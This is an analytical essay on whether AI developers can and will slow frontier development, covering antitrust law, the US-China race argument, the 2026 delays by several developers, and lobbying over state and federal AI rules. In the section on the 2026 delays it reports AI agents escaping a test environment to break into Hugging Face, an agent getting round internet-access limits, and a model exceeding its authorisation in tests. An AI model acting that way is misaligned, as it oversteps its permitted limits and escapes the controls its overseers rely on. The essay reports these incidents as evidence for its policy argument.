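A contract between AI companies to slow down together might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some of these agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

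*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a scheme in which developers would tell one another when a model failed a safety threshold, and all would pause until they had reduced the risk. Felstead thinks it could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. But a court could easily treat it as a restriction on output, one of the standard examples of an illegal restraint of trade. Even OpenAI's charter may raise antitrust problems. In it, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance.

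Existing antitrust exceptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act places qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of three times that amount. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not protect a joint pause. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts exchanges about cyber threats, but it will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

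Antitrust enforcers have also given companies little guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, they asked for comments on replacements in February 2026 but had issued no new guidelines by July. Felstead argues that uncertainty alone can stop companies from cooperating. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and he suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators.

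In his September essay on pacing, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thinks they want barriers against new competitors. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's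 antitrust division, also sees no need for one, because the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, invited developers with concerns to come and see him.

These replies are convincing for some kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warning other developers about a new attack or a weakness in their models is very similar. An agreement about capabilities, release dates or the pace of development is different because companies compete on all three. Lehane's talks appear to have concerned safety cooperation rather than a joint slowdown, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI,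 Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. So he and Amodei may both be right. Developers can probably share warnings without a waiver, but a binding agreement to slow down would be much riskier.

Even if officials were friendly, companies could still face private lawsuits. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal pact when they publicly agreed with Amodei's essay, and that slower progress would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to each company slowing down on its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, a firm that expects its rivals to keep racing has no reason to slow down alone.

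In the model, firms can slow down without a contract by watching each other and matching pace. Felstead notes that purely unilateral action lacks the agreement that Section 1 requires. But each firm still has to expect the other to hold back, and public statements are an obvious way to create that expectation. The California plaintiffs treat such statements as evidence of a conspiracy. If the court accepts that view, firms will face legal risk even if they slow down together without an explicit agreement.

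Congress has been considering an antitrust exception that would help AI developers warn each other about certain threats but would not change how the law treats agreements on the pace of development. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed the exception, which would cover sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Their bill reportedly became part of the annual defence bill, which was still stuck in the Senate in early November.

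Felstead would go further and let companies restrict output through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process when they can show that this reduces a specific risk. Those conditions partly answer Ferguson's concern, because without them, companies could use safety as an excuse for a slowdown that kept prices high or shut out competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to letting a few companies write the rules behind a waiver. A law setting the same limit for every developer would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves. The companies that most want a common limit therefore depend on a government to impose it.

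### The argument from China

A US law could stop American developers from racing one another, but it could not slow a developer in China. Fudenberg and Koh write about firms but suggest that their results might also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, a government, like a company, can be willing to slow down but unable to count on its rival to do the same.

Many officials and companies argue instead that safety rules make the United States less secure, because the rules slow American developers down and give China time to overtake them. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the US government about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws and presented a single national framework as a way to keep pace with China, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech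 Policy Roundup*.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even if national security is the only goal. He rejects its assumptions that a technological lead lasts, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that moving faster without them makes a country safer.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a rival can catch up that quickly, a few months gained by dropping safety rules won't give a country a lasting advantage. But his figures come from a report published in 2025, and the gap may have changed since. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, could also answer that a short lead is enough if it comes at the right moment.

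Abiri argues that rules need not slow innovation, based partly on studies of environmental regulation. These have found that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that rules can encourage cleaner technologies. He adds that companies find clear rules easier to plan around than uncertain liability. This is a good argument for many forms of oversight, such as audits that take place while development continues, which may delay a country very little. It is a weaker argument for delayed deployment, since a six-month hold on a model delays its release by six months however well the law is drafted. The China argument is therefore stronger against delay than against inspection.

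Abiri also argues that being ahead in AI does not make a country safe from it. AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that nobody can control could harm the leader as well as the follower. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is possible only because a disaster would harm both sides, but both may still race in the middle range. Abiri concludes that the only way to win is not to play. This may be wrong for a country acting alone, since its rival could keep racing and create the same danger for both. The shared danger is therefore a better reason to seek a joint limit than to stop unilaterally.

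A joint limit would also require the leader to let its rival catch up, as the firm in front eventually does in the model's pacing equilibrium. US officials currently reject this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American developers must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A country that insists on staying ahead can slow down only if something else slows its rival. Restrictions on chip exports might slow China, and Washington tightened them again on 16 November, but they are a major source of friction between the US and Chinese governments.

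### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's summit with Trump, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China. It was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). Bessent later said it aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

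Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That probably made agreement easier, since neither government had to limit how capable its systems became. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

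At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue has held the formal session planned for November. The two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

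Governments can make agreements that antitrust law might bar companies from making, but no higher authority can enforce them. The United States and China would each have to judge whether the other was complying. Shared testing methods could help them reach similar estimates of the danger, and each would learn through an incident channel about accidents the other chose to report. To keep to a common pace, each would also need to know how capable the other's unreleased models were, and none of the aims Bessent listed covers that.

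## What developers have done when delay was costly

A developer that expects its rivals to keep racing has little commercial reason to slow down alone, yet in 2026 several developers stopped training runs, tests and launches. They lost time and sales by doing so, which makes these decisions better evidence of what the companies want than anything they published. The strength of that evidence depends on how much a company lost by the delay and what else it stood to gain.

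### The delays of 2026

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. For two weeks it stopped the work that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in another training run got round the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according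 to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

Days later, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

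In its longest known delay, Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts. In August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

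Amodei's 30 November essay covered several delays at Anthropic. The company had paused the general release of some new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A separate six-week delay applied to the pretraining of the next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data.

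Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

| When (2026) | Developer | What it held back | How long | Trigger | Probable cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | It judged the model too dangerous for the public | Part of a lead of several months |
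| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face break-in | Later launches |
| August | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Probably its own models' break-ins during tests | Slower training and testing |
| By mid-September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
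| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its top models | Until it had better safeguards | An agent that got round internet limits | Lost research and product time |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Sales of a finished model |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of some new models | Until its classifiers improve | Classifiers below its own standard | Later launches |
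| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Higher standards, with no incident | Six weeks of progress |

No government appears to have asked for any of these delays. The clearest case of a hold that came from officials is the temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5.

### What six weeks cost Anthropic

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of what a delay could cost. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, which implies third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. More than 80% of that came from models less than six months old. At that rate, six weeks of sales from recent models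 would bring in a little over $6 billion.

The real cost was probably much lower, since customers can keep buying the existing models while they wait. Anthropic also had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus. But a developer whose newest models earn most of its money can't fall far behind. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead.

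Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens from the teams that train and run its models. Those people could otherwise have been improving its products.

Some of this work would make sense for a company interested only in profit. One purpose of the delay was to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft. Better security protects the public, because criminals or hostile states could use stolen weights to run the model without its safeguards, but it also protects some of Anthropic's most valuable property.

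Outsiders cannot check the delay directly. Tech Trenches, a sceptical technology blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone will decide when the model is ready to train. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company had already disclosed, in its October prospectus, a pretraining delay of more than a month to guard against theft of its weights. This was probably the same delay. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something.

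Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and then to everyone else as leadership. The two descriptions are compatible, because the delay is evidence of commitment only if it could hurt investors. It is less clear how much it could hurt them. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, which may explain much of the rise.

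### Acts that point the other way

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

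In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, a firm that is level with a racing rival makes nobody safer by stopping, which is one defence of the change. But the change also removed the promise in the situation where Anthropic would lose most by pausing, and so where the promise would have mattered most. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it did in November, but rivals and governments now have less basis for predicting whether it will. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that too depends on the company's own judgment.

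On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. It began the rollout two days later. It reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Reaching that level therefore led to restrictions on use, but not to a long delay. That may be a reasonable way to handle a dangerous capability if the restrictions hold. It gives less protection against a model that acts on its own initiative, because such a model can do damage without a malicious customer.

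Anthropic also kept launching products while it argued for a slower pace. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and according to Tech Trenches, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. These launches are consistent with the essay, in which Amodei asked for slower progress at the frontier, not an end to releases. But most of what Anthropic was selling before its listing had come out with no visible delay.

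### Revenue and share offerings

Anthropic raised $26 billion through a private placement in addition to its record public offering in November. Its shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, 17% above the offer price (The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By the end of the month its market value had settled at around $1.3 trillion (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

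In June, OpenAI, which is still private, was reportedly considering delaying its listing to 2027 to hold out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). It now plans to list in the first half of that year. It is also seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, having cut both targets because of weak demand, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The postponed listing is therefore not evidence of concern about safety, even though it came in the same year as the training pauses.

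On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The company's structure makes it easier to take that time. The founders hold a special share that will let them largely run the company indefinitely, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Outside shareholders would therefore struggle to force faster launches, but they could also do little if the founders broke their promise.

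Lenders and suppliers are harder to ignore. Yeni Şafak reports that since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, almost 13 times its annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. It must pay regardless of its sales. A six-week delay would barely affect its ability to pay, but a two-year delay might weaken it.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, observes that the company is asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while conceding that capability could outpace safety (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

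### Chief executives and their staff

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after the summer's break-ins. He argued that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the chance of serious trouble if developers used the time for alignment work.

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) describes why Amodei thought a 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. He believed the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people, so studying their alignment risks was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind after AI systems began to speed up the building of their successors, at Anthropic and elsewhere, and after a group of agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

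The essay proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and has since brought in the testing organisations METR and SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Amodei did not promise to slow down alone, and in November he again rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

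Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Musk's endorsement required nothing of him. Altman's promise is more meaningful because outsiders can see whether he keeps it, and evaluators inside the company could find things it would prefer to hide.

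Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to his company's delay of Muse. His example does show that a developer can doubt the need for a common slowdown and still hold back a model it considers unready. But a company can decide that its own model is unready much more easily than it can deal with a danger caused by the whole industry's pace. If the main risk is that the industry is moving faster than safety research, companies' decisions about their own products may not be enough.

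Some employees had asked for government help before their chief executives did, in the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They called for slowing automated AI development, but Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this conflicted with at least one company's business plan. He describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the plan and says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. He also concludes that, apart from admitting evaluators, the company would pace itself only if the whole industry did.

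The same company can therefore contain people who want a government to slow a process and managers who tell investors that they depend on it. These positions can overlap. An engineer who signs the letter can keep automating research, believing that stopping alone would achieve nothing, and a manager can do the same while hoping for a common rule. Staff may find it easier to ask for that rule because they don't answer to lenders and customers, although those with shares or options also lose if growth slows. The signatories don't speak for all employees. Staff views matter most when they can affect a decision, as those of OpenAI's researchers did when they raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra.

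### Concern, reputation or expected rules

The delays have at least three possible explanations. Developers may be worried about harm to the public, protecting their reputations and limiting their legal liability, or preparing for rules they expect governments to impose. Most of the delays fit more than one explanation, but not equally well.

Developers who are worried about harm would sometimes delay before an accident embarrasses them, and would hold back internal work that the public cannot see. The Mythos delay fits this well, since it started months before the summer's break-ins became public and used up part of Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's pause of its largest training run and Anthropic's limits on its employees' use of a model also fit, since few outsiders would have noticed if the companies had carried on. Anthropic got some publicity from calling Mythos too dangerous for the public,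 which may have offset some of what it lost by delaying.

Concern for reputation better explains the timing of the pauses in August and September. OpenAI acted after the Hugging Face break-in became public, and the press reported its wider September pause alongside news that its agents had probed government websites. A developer also has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

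Reputation is a weaker explanation for the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The news came out through the *Wall Street Journal*, so OpenAI does not seem to have been using it to advertise its caution. Liability could explain the decision, because OpenAI might have had to pay for damage done by a model it knew exceeded its authority. So could a more ordinary commercial motive, since customers don't want a product that ignores their instructions.

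Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Yet thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that new AI laws should not weaken existing liability, and that a company should not escape liability merely by complying with them. A company that mainly wanted to avoid paying damages would be unlikely to ask for this. But Amodei also wants liability to depend on whether a company failed to take reasonable care, and a documented record of delays would make it easier for a company to show in court that it had been careful.

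Anthropic's November measures look most like preparation for expected rules. Amodei published his second essay less than a month after midterm elections in which, according to Johnson, many voters turned against AI and the industry's influence on policy. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, a shorter version of the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. If Congress adopted such a rule, Anthropic would already have practice following it.

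The training delay itself is harder to attribute to the election, because Anthropic had disclosed what was probably the same delay in its prospectus on 26 October. The election could still explain it if the company already expected a Democratic victory by then. Mythos is a clearer exception, because Anthropic began holding it back in February, long before Jeffries made his promise.

Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in the same month, which is difficult to explain as preparation for stricter rules and probably didn't improve its reputation for caution. The change makes more sense if Anthropic's leaders do worry about harm but won't fall behind a rival to prevent it. The delays are consistent with that explanation. The longest that Anthropic is known to have accepted lasted about four months and, by Amodei's account, used up only part of a lead. A developer with this attitude will accept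 a short delay on its own, but a government that wants a longer one will probably have to impose it on the developer's rivals as well.

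## Lobbying, campaign money and regulatory capture

A government can impose a longer delay than developers would choose, but developers influence what the government wants. They pay lobbyists, fund election campaigns and supply much of the technical knowledge that officials use. When a developer and a government back the same safety rule, both may have seen that it serves the public, or the developer may have persuaded the government to back a rule that mainly serves the developer.

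Lobbying can make officials' support weaker evidence that a proposal serves the public, even if nobody acts corruptly. Suppose that without lobbying, officials would back 80% of the proposals that serve the public and 20% of those that don't. A good proposal would be four times as likely as a bad one to win their support. Now suppose that companies lobby for every proposal and persuade officials to back half of those they would have rejected, good and bad alike. Officials would then back 90% of the good proposals and 60% of the bad ones, so a good proposal would be only 1.5 times as likely to win their support.

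### Who supplies the expertise

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. A law that companies asked for is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest. Some industry involvement is useful because companies know things about their systems that regulators don't.

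In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy. Most worked in the United States, as congressional staff, academics or members of think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

| Channel | Interviews that named it | Example |
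|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an arms race with China |
| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund like-minded candidates |

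The counts show what experts thought important, which may differ from what changed policy. The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through personal referrals. The interviews also took place before the AI industry's heavy campaign spending of 2026, so donations might rank higher now. Most experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

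Developers can set the agenda by adopting a practice before any law requires it. One interviewee said that company announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later required large developers to have frameworks of this kind, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes. This may well be good policy, but a legislature that starts from what companies already do is less likely to consider rules that none of them has tried.

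*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. The researchers counted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on AI policy sent to US federal agencies. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators.

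They measured what agencies received, but not whether it changed any rule. They also left out reports attached to the comments, so a company that relied on a long attachment would appear to have offered little evidence. A company that can meet officials privately also has less need to persuade them in public.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to frame the debate and ways of getting round existing laws. However, news outlets tend to cover conflict, so these counts can't show how common capture is. A company can also succeed in framing a debate without getting the policy it wants.

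### Lobbyists, former officials and warnings about leaving

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying*, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, both records at the time (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to their filings (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

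These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $6,000 of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But the money pays for a lot of contact with officials. The advocacy group Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

Lobbying filings list the subjects discussed but often omit what the company asked for. OpenAI reported contacts about safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, descriptions that could cover anything from a narrow safeguard to a broad exemption. Some lobbying is defensive. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, whose models then went offline while it tried to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid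 AI policy fights* (2026). A company in that position may be lobbying mainly to get its products back on sale.

People who move between government and industry bring contacts and expertise. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. But former employees don't always support their old industry. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, sponsors a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

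Companies can also warn that they will take their business elsewhere. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but a few days later he said it had no plans to leave. Such a warning can influence a government even if the company would probably stay, because the government would lose jobs and tax revenue if the company left. US states are especially vulnerable to these warnings because a company can move to another state and keep selling to the same customers.

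### What developers sought on four sets of rules

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their largest models from causing or enabling critical harms, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter to its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and warning that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, while Musk supported it.

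Anthropic first asked for amendments, including limits on the state's power to act before a model had done any harm. The legislature made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which focuses on transparency and caps penalties at $1 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have let developers choose which regulator to answer to.

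New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. In June 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had no official position on the bill but that large fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsors replied that it did not cover small companies. By the time Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, its text was nearly identical to SB 53's, though it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the final law while calling for federal legislation.

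The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, although Google said that the act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

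OpenAI and Anthropic agreed more with the states as the bills required less of them. Their support for the final RAISE Act is therefore weaker evidence of a shared interest in safety than support for the original SB 1047 would have been. It does show that both companies could accept published safety frameworks and incident reports, which they had resisted less than a duty enforced by the courts.

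### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, could undo these agreements. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI rules for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. Senator Ted Cruz then led an attempt to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, which Amodei publicly opposed as too blunt. The House passed a version in a budget bill (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*), but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

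A weakness of the moratorium was that it put no federal rules in place of the state laws. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) looked at earlier technologies and found that Congress does not usually preempt state law without replacing it. Supporters of preemption tried again with the annual defence bill and failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026).

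Trump then acted without Congress, issuing a December 2025 order that assigned a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). A president generally can't cancel a state law by order, but he can pressure the state. Fiefia says in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the White House sent Utah a memo calling his bill "unfixable", and that the bill never reached a vote. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one after xAI and the Justice Department sued, but before any court had ruled.

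In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and opposed creating a new AI regulator. A bipartisan House draft in June would have barred states for three years from regulating AI development, while placing safety duties on the largest developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission rejected it within hours.

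On 23 July two of the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, making federal law a ceiling that states could not exceed. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a version that would instead make federal law a floor, so stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). By the end of November she had not published the full text. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Politico reporting relayed by Lau and colleagues. Representative Lieu, who will be in the Democratic leadership, has said he would reject a ceiling.

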